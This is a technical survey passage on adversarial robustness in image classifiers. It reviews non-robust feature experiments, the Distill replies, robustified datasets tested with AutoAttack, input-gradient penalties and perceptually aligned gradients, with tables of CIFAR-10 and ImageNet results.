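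### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

The reverse experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough for ordinary accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat", for example.

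One version gave each image a random wrong class. The other gave every class a fixed replacement, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on the random-label set scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test images, and one trained on the fixed-relabelling set scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%.

The fixed version is the harder test because its robust features consistently indicate the wrong label. A network that relied on them would label a real dog "cat". When Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the test images by the same rule, their network's predictions matched only 16.2% of the new labels, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations. When they generated the attacks from an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

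The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary PGD perturbations contain features that help classify unmodified images. It also offers a reason why attacks transfer, since two networks that learn the same non-robust features will fail on the same perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures, and those that learned more from the fixed-relabelling set were also easier to fool with images made for the original network. The experiment doesn't measure how well any network resists attack, and it doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on such features.

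### The replies in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published other researchers' comments on the paper, with replies. Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, pushed up to 1.1, and half are dogs, pushed up to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. The feature now weakly indicates the assigned label, so a network can learn from it. With fixed relabelling, every image labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates the original class rather than the assigned one.

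Goh measured the leak with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier. Because the features are linear, Goh could certify their robustness analytically for ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.25. A linear classifier that used only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-label set. This is well above chance, so robust features explain part of the random-label result. After training on the fixed-relabelling set, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class.

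Goh presents these as shares of totals of 88% and 44%. The 88% matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for a subset of ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage may account for more of the total than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear one cannot. None of this affects the fixed-relabelling result, which is the main support for the argument for non-robust features.

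Wallace (2019) questioned in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network for two epochs (passes through the training data), had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which the new network learns from the wrong labels what the first network had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this transfer of features was exactly their hypothesis, and that a network could not learn to classify real images this way if the features were useless.

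Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks from which a new network learns nothing useful. The method searches for a perturbation that makes one network misclassify an image while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classify it correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment, training on ordinary PGD images gave 23.7% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 2.5% for the non-transferring images.

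So a network can have weaknesses that do not correspond to any useful evidence in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough. For robustified data, the finding raises the opposite worry, that removing the fragile features would leave the bugs in place.

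### Stronger attacks on the trained networks

Ilyas and colleagues published their results before AutoAttack existed. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, later used AutoAttack to test small networks trained on a robustified dataset and found almost no robustness. The networks did well against the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack but badly against its other parts. Tsilivis and colleagues called this "fake robustness" and traced it to gradient masking caused by overconfident class scores.

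In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) got better results than Tsilivis and colleagues, partly because they randomly altered images during training, a common practice called data augmentation that Tsilivis and colleagues had not used. Without augmentation, Li and Wang's network had an accuracy of 4.27% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Random flips and crops raised this to 12.37%.

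The result also depends on which network supplies the features. The 12.37% comes from a dataset built with a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Li and colleagues report 3.52% for supervised training on a dataset built with a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network chooses one particular wrong class. The table shows the results of each attack on networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images.

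| Study | Budget | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ℓ2 0.5 | PGD | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 18.93% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ∞ 4/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 14.35% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 12.37% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 0.02% and 0.98% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ℓ∞ 3/255 | Targeted PGD, 100 steps | 42.2% |
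| Crawford and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Targeted PGD, 100 steps | 2.0% |

Masked gradients therefore don't account for the original result. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack is only three points lower than under PGD, and some of that gap may come from differences between the networks. The robustness is real but small, and it nearly disappears at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 61.6% at that budget under the same targeted attack. Both of their figures probably overstate robustness, because a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, while AutoAttack accepts any wrong class.

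Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, mixed robustified images into ordinary training batches. Robust accuracy rose with the share of robustified images, and clean accuracy fell by only about four points even when that share was 90%. The evidence for this defence is limited, because they measured robust accuracy only with PGD, using seven steps for the ℓ∞ attacks. When they instead rotated and shifted the test images, networks trained entirely on robustified images did worse than networks trained on natural ones.

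### Are robust features insufficient?

Li and colleagues concluded that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that the training procedure also has to counter weaknesses in the network. They based this on the AutoAttack results and on tests of three self-supervised methods, which do not use labels. They trained networks on robustified images with each method, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's hidden features. None of these networks was more than slightly robust. The worst, trained by contrastive learning (matching up altered copies of the same image), kept 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

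This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a robustified image still contains the fragile features of its starting image. The construction only stops those features from predicting the label, which doesn't discourage a method trained without labels from learning them. The supervised results are stronger evidence, because the labels should have steered the network towards robust features.

Li and colleagues used the same techniques to test whether non-robust features are useful in general. They divided the accuracy from each kind of feature by the accuracy from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four learning methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, and attacks made for one learning method rarely fooled networks trained by another. They see non-robust features as shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. This qualifies the claim that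 such features are "real", but a supervised classifier that depends on these shortcuts is still just as vulnerable to attack.

### Separating bugs from features

Crawford and colleagues sorted successful attacks into two kinds to find the cause of the remaining gap. Some attacks change evidence that other networks also use, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a weakness specific to one network.

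To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. If an attack alters real features of the data, the copies should also see a changed image. If it exploits a bug, their answers should hardly move. The score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

where f̃ is the average output of the four copies, x is the original image and x_adv the attacked one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The denominator ρ is the average distance between unmodified images of the two classes involved. If cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart, and an attack that turns a cat into a "dog" moves the copies' output by 0.04, the score is 0.05 and the attack is probably a bug. A score near 1 means that the copies see about as large a change as between a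 real cat and a real dog.

Two checks support the score. In the first, training on mislabelled images built from low-scoring attacks gave test accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks, which agrees with Nakkiran's finding. In the second, random crops, flips and colour changes returned the attacked network to the original label on 85.7% of low-scoring attacks, whereas ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time.

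If the robustified data had left the network with robust features and unprotected bugs, most successful attacks on it should have low scores. The next table shows, for three CIFAR-10 networks, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues did not report the adversarially trained network's share at 3/255.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Robustified data | Adversarial training |
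|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network trained on robustified data has lost nearly all its robust accuracy, and fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks look like bugs. The rest change features that the copies also use. On a dataset of house-number photographs, 14.0% of the successful attacks looked like bugs, and robust accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

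Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features return during ordinary training, even on images built to exclude them. They checked this further by using the network trained on robustified data as the source for a second robustified dataset. The new images mostly looked like their starting images, as they do when the source is an ordinary network. They should have looked like their target classes if the network had kept robust features.

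The evidence supports the explanation well at 8/255 but less well at small budgets. At 3/255, the network trained on robustified data scores 42.2% and the adversarially trained one scores 83.2%. Two fifths of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified data are low-scoring, so bugs could account for a good part of the gap.

The score also assumes that an attack that fools all four copies exploits a feature of the data. The copies share the attacked network's architecture, data and training method, so the attack might instead exploit a flaw common to that method. Li and colleagues' finding that attacks seldom transfer between learning methods makes this a real possibility. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum and that the assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets.

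### Entangled features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already suggested how fragile features could come back even if the dataset was built without them. They argued that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features detect. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose, and an image of the whole dog will usually include the nose.

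They tested this using the two datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, in which only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than guessing. When the training labels were chosen at random, the networks scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10 images robustified with adversarially trained networks, where guessing gives 10%.

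Leakage could explain some of that result, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with fixed relabelling, which should push accuracy below chance if the features are separate. Accuracy was 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, well above the 11.1% expected from guessing. The experiment shows some entanglement, but it can't measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from it.

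Entanglement can explain why non-robust features return. An image that matches an adversarially trained network's features for "dog" has to contain dog-like patterns, and those patterns include fragile parts that also predict the label. A network trained in the ordinary way can rely on these parts alone. Adversarial training discourages this because the attacks keep destroying them. If this explanation is right, Li and colleagues were correct that robustified data is not enough, but their experiments did not test networks that relied only on robust features.

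Other researchers have tried to optimise the training data directly instead of copying features into it. Wu, Li and colleagues treat this as three nested optimisation problems in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), and prove that their method finds a suitable dataset in a simplified model of robust and non-robust features. Anyone could then train a robust network faster, without generating attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues also learned a dataset for this purpose. Networks trained on it were more robust at small attack budgets than those trained on the robustified images, but they showed the same sign of masked gradients, with high accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and low accuracy under the others.

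A network trained on data with no fragile features may still not be robust. Nakkiran made a synthetic dataset of all-black and all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it began to memorise the wrong labels.

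## Penalties on the size and direction of input gradients

A penalty on the input gradient targets how steeply a network's loss rises when an image changes slightly. Robustified images change what the network learns from but don't stop this steep rise. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes with that value. Researchers have tried to make these numbers small and to control the gradient's direction, which appears as a pattern when the numbers are displayed as an image.

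### Deriving the penalty

For a very small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate called a first-order expansion:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

The attacker picks δ to make the last term as large as the budget allows. This is the same problem as for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the answer is again the budget times the dual norm:

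$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

Suppose an image has three pixel values, with loss gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raises the first and third values by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The estimated loss rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side by running an attack at every step. The right-hand side involves only the clean image, so a trainer can lower it without an attack. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise

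$$\lambda_{CE}\,L(x)+\lambda_{GN}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Here L is the cross-entropy loss and ε is the budget, 4/255. Dividing ε by σ = 0.225, the standard deviation used to rescale the pixels, converts this budget to the scale of the network's inputs. If both weights were 1, the objective would be the expansion itself. Their main experiment uses λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2, which puts more emphasis on robustness.

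*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives some evidence that the approximation works in practice. Networks trained with an ℓ1 gradient penalty closely matched networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty matched those trained on ℓ2 attacks.

### Differentiating through the gradient

Penalizing the input gradient puts a derivative in the training objective, and training must then differentiate that derivative with respect to every weight. For a network with one weight w and one input x, both positive, and a loss of ½(wx)², the input gradient is w²x. If the penalty is the size of this gradient, its derivative with respect to w is 2wx, which is positive, so gradient descent on the penalty makes w smaller.

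In a large network, software does the same thing by differentiating twice. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and records the calculation, then uses that record to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this technique as "double backpropagation" in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second round. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compute the gradient's direction d, treat it as fixed, and measure how much the loss changes over a short step h in that direction:

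$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

This needs only two ordinary backward passes, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

### Why the expansion holds only for tiny changes

The straight-line estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes. Finlay and Oberman account for the error with an extra term:

$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)$$

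The term ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds the estimate, over all images and all perturbations within the budget. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the network changes its answer, the dual norm of the gradient is 10 and the budget is 0.05. The estimated rise is 0.5, so the image looks safe. But if ω is 0.6, the loss could rise by 1.1 and the attack could succeed. When the loss is smooth, ω is proportional to the square of the budget, so halving the budget halves the estimated rise but quarters the error. The estimate becomes exact only as the budget approaches zero.

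A small gradient therefore protects an image only if ω is also small and the loss starts well below the level at which the network errs. Rescaling the class scores, for instance, can shrink the gradient without moving the decision boundary. The penalty acts at the clean image and does not directly control ω, although Finlay and Oberman argue that their finite step samples the loss a short distance away and so gives some control.

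Other local descriptions of a network have the same limit. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds a network's most sensitive input directions from which hidden units are switched on at the clean image. This description fails once a perturbation switches many units on or off.

### Early penalties

Serious use of gradient penalties against attacks began with Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient in small networks that classified handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. These networks resisted one-step attacks transferred from other networks well, and at large perturbation budgets they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. However, they seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. The adversarial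 training in the comparison also used one-step attacks, so it was a weak baseline by later standards.

Related methods penalised the whole Jacobian. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) added the penalty in a second phase after ordinary training, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reported its main results mostly on handwritten digits.

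Finlay and Oberman made a more demanding comparison. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the most successful attack on each image. The table gives accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates. The penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
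| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 hours |

The penalty clearly works, and it takes half the computation of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman called it competitive and put adversarial training's advantage at about five points. That figure matches the comparison with the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which beats the penalised network on all three accuracy measures. But the network adversarially trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points at that budget.

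The results on ImageNet were much worse. At 8/255, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for only about 4% of images. That experiment penalized the squared ℓ2 norm, which is not dual to the ℓ∞ norm used in the attack, and this mismatch may explain part of the failure.

### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the gradient penalty because gradient size differs so sharply between robust and ordinary networks. They compared two published versions of Swin-B, a vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers). The average ℓ1 gradient norm was 3,892 in the ordinary version and 37 in the adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, the average was 11 for images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 for images on which it succeeded.

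They then trained Swin-B with the penalty on clean ImageNet images for 100 epochs, starting from a pretrained network. The adversarially trained network in the comparison started from the same point and was trained with a three-step PGD attack at 4/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
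| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255 the penalised network has 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. The gap in robust accuracy shrinks from 4.54 points at 4/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255, as one would expect if the expansion is more accurate for small changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened the gaps at 2/255 and 1/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

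A training step took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training. An ordinary training step took 0.75 seconds. The difference between the penalty and adversarial training would be larger if adversarial training used more attack steps, since each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass.

### Checks for gradient masking

Any method that shrinks gradients could simply be hiding them from the attack, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks beyond the standard AutoAttack:

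- Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points.
- An extended version of AutoAttack, with another loss and an untargeted boundary attack, raised it by 0.08 points.
- Images made by running 100-step PGD on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy. The same attack run on the penalised network itself reduced its accuracy to 54%.
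- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

These checks, especially the transferred attack, are strong evidence that the robustness is real. None of them is an attack designed around the penalty, but the penalty is applied only during training and adds no component to the model that an attacker would have to bypass.

The penalty also avoided the collapse that affects training on one-step attacks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same architecture on a one-step attack, it had 52% accuracy under that attack at epoch 57 but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

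### The part played by smooth activations

The most likely reason the penalty did so much better than in 2019 is the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. Older networks usually use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The penalty depends on these slopes, so it can jump when a unit's input crosses zero, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent then has no guarantee of lowering it. Swin transformers use GELU, which follows nearly the same curve as ReLU but bends gradually.

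They tested this on ResNet-50 by replacing every ReLU with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function. They fine-tuned each version for three epochs, then trained copies with the penalty and with adversarial training for 50 epochs, using the same recipe throughout. The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
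|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and one point with adversarial training. Since only the activation changed, this is good evidence that it caused the difference. But the ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that training failed at this penalty strength. A weaker penalty might have produced a more accurate and more robust ReLU network. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and kept 41% accuracy at 8/255.

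Even smooth networks collapsed if the learning rate started too high or if the optimiser did not adapt its step size for each weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that these training choices may also have held back earlier work.

They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy and adversarial training gave 42.05%. Their clean accuracies were 77.74% and 69.81%, respectively. This is a weak benchmark because the older and larger network from Mądry and colleagues outperforms both models on clean and attacked images.

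### What remains of the gap

The gradient at clean images has an average ℓ2 length of 0.31 for both Swin-B networks, so larger gradients there do not explain the remaining gap between them. The ordinary network's average is 28.7. Average curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the image changes, is also nearly equal for the Swin-B networks, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network.

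The two networks differ away from the clean images. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards their attacked versions, gradient size and curvature rose faster in the penalised network, which they suggest may have overfitted to the clean images. In terms of the earlier bound, training had made the gradient term equally small in both networks but left the penalised one with a larger error term. The two networks are 4.5 points apart under attack, but measuring the proxy at clean images would have shown almost no difference between them.

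Penalising the gradient at other points helps only slightly unless those points come from an attack. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, robust accuracy rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images gave 56.49%, but this reintroduces the computation needed to generate attacks.

Training changes that need less compute might lower curvature. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a larger learning rate lowers curvature with respect to the input. However, they tested whether explanations of a network's answers stay stable under attack, not whether the answers themselves do.

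### Gradients that look like images

The gradients of robust networks also look different. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe a demonstration that starts with any image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score of a chosen target class. The result is a grainy version of the original image if the network is ordinary, but features of the target class appear if it was adversarially trained. Researchers call gradients that produce such features perceptually aligned.

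Kaur and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. The base network in their main experiment was trained on images with random noise rather than on attacks, so perceptual alignment is not unique to adversarial training.

This raises the question of whether alignment can produce robustness. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trained networks to have Jacobians that resemble images and reported that this improved robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, later tested the idea more systematically with the objective

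$$L(x)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

where f_c is the network's score for class c and g_c is a target gradient for that class. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The objective therefore rewards direction and places no explicit limit on size.

Nobody knows the "correct" perceptually aligned gradient for an image, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them subtract the current image from a representative of the target class, so the gradient for "horse" points from the current image towards a horse. The representative was a single training image, the average of all training images in the class, or the image most similar to the current one in a sample of the class.

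The fourth came from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Such a model estimates the direction that makes a noisy image x_t more probable, either in general or as a member of a given class. Subtracting one estimate from the other isolates the part that is specific to the class:

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues chose a moderate amount of noise because with too much, the direction is barely related to the image, and with too little, the two estimates almost cancel. None of the four methods uses a robust classifier, since using one would have made the experiment circular.

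The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. Both robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned to class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned to most similar image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
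| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |

All four targets produced substantial robustness to the ℓ2 attack, although even a single arbitrary photograph per class is a crude guide to human perception. Clean accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. The diffusion version did best. At the ℓ2 budget, it was five points behind the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. At the ℓ∞ budget, which neither network was trained for, it was four points ahead of that network but nearly 14 points behind the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

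Results varied with the data and the architecture. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version scored 43.53% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adversarial training did better, scoring 14.63% to the diffusion version's 8.24%. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.02% at the ℓ2 budget with diffusion targets and 42.99% with ℓ2 adversarial training. With the three simpler targets, it reached at most 15.47% at that budget and close to 0% against the ℓ∞ attack.

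Some of the diffusion version's success may come from a general benefit to training. On the vision transformer it raised clean accuracy from 80.51% to 85.75%, and Ganz and colleagues suggest that it acts as a useful regulariser when data are scarce. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, also raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

### Aligning gradients with edges

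On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, the diffusion version scored only 5.50% at the ℓ∞ budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on image edges, and then tried a simpler target on full ImageNet. They measured edges by how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, then trained Swin-B so that its class gradients pointed in the same direction as the edge map. For each image they sampled one class, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability.

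The table compares the result with the earlier networks. The last two columns give the average correlation between edge strength and gradient size at each pixel, both on a logarithmic scale, for class scores and for the loss. (The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 56.16% in this comparison and 56.12% in the earlier one.)

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Edge correlation, class score | Edge correlation, loss |
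|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Edge alignment raised robust accuracy from zero to 35.02%, about 62% of the robust accuracy from adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

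Two failed variants complicate that conclusion. When they tried to align the gradient of the loss with the edges, training made no progress and the network was not robust. When they instead aligned the saliency map, which records the largest absolute gradient at each pixel and so ignores its sign, training succeeded and the gradients looked like the images. But the signs of the gradients flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and the network was still not robust.

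Copying a property of robust models' gradients does not always make a model more robust. Adversarially trained Swin-B has unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, but when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the gradient penalty on that channel to imitate this, both clean and robust accuracy fell slightly.

### Why robust networks have aligned gradients

An explanation that runs from robustness to alignment comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, and researchers picture this part as a curved surface called the data manifold. A small change along the surface gives another realistic image, while a change off the surface adds something like static. Srinivas and colleagues call a gradient aligned if little of it points off the surface:

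$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f-P_x\nabla_x f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2}\le\rho$$

where P_x keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the surface at x. They prove that, for vanishingly small random noise, this fraction equals the share of the network's response that comes from the off-surface part of the noise. Alignment is then the same thing as being relatively insensitive to off-surface changes.

They argue that robust training has this effect because a network needs some gradient along the surface to distinguish classes, but needs none off it. A penalty on gradient size can therefore remove the off-surface part with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, stronger regularisation first made their networks less sensitive to off-surface noise, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still more regularisation, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped sharply.

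With both the gradient penalty and other methods, the similarity between the networks' gradients and those of a diffusion model rose with regularisation up to an intermediate strength and then declined. This alignment is thus a common by-product of moderately robust training, which explains why it is a useful sign of robustness among networks trained in these ways.

The result gives much less support to the reverse inference. The fraction compares two parts of the gradient but does not measure its total size, so a network could have a perfectly aligned gradient and still respond strongly to small changes along the surface. The proof also covers only vanishingly small random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the direction and can move the input a measurable distance.

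### Does alignment help at a fixed gradient size?

A small example shows how the gradient's direction and size interact. Suppose two classes lie on a horizontal line at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a classifier uses the sign of the score x₁ + 3x₂. It labels both points correctly, but each is only 1/√10 (about 0.32) from the decision boundary in ℓ2 distance. The aligned classifier, with score x₁, ignores the vertical direction, which increases that distance to 1.

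The original classifier has the longer gradient, so perhaps size explains everything. Dividing its score by √10 gives both classifiers a gradient of length 1, but the distance is still 0.32, because the score at each point has shrunk to 0.32 as well. At a fixed gradient size, alignment helps here by increasing the score. For a deep network, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is

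$$\text{distance}\approx\frac{\text{score of correct class}-\text{best wrong score}}{\text{dual norm of the gradient of that difference}}$$

Two networks with the same numerator and denominator have the same estimate, whatever the direction of their gradients. Direction could still matter through curvature, which the estimate leaves out.

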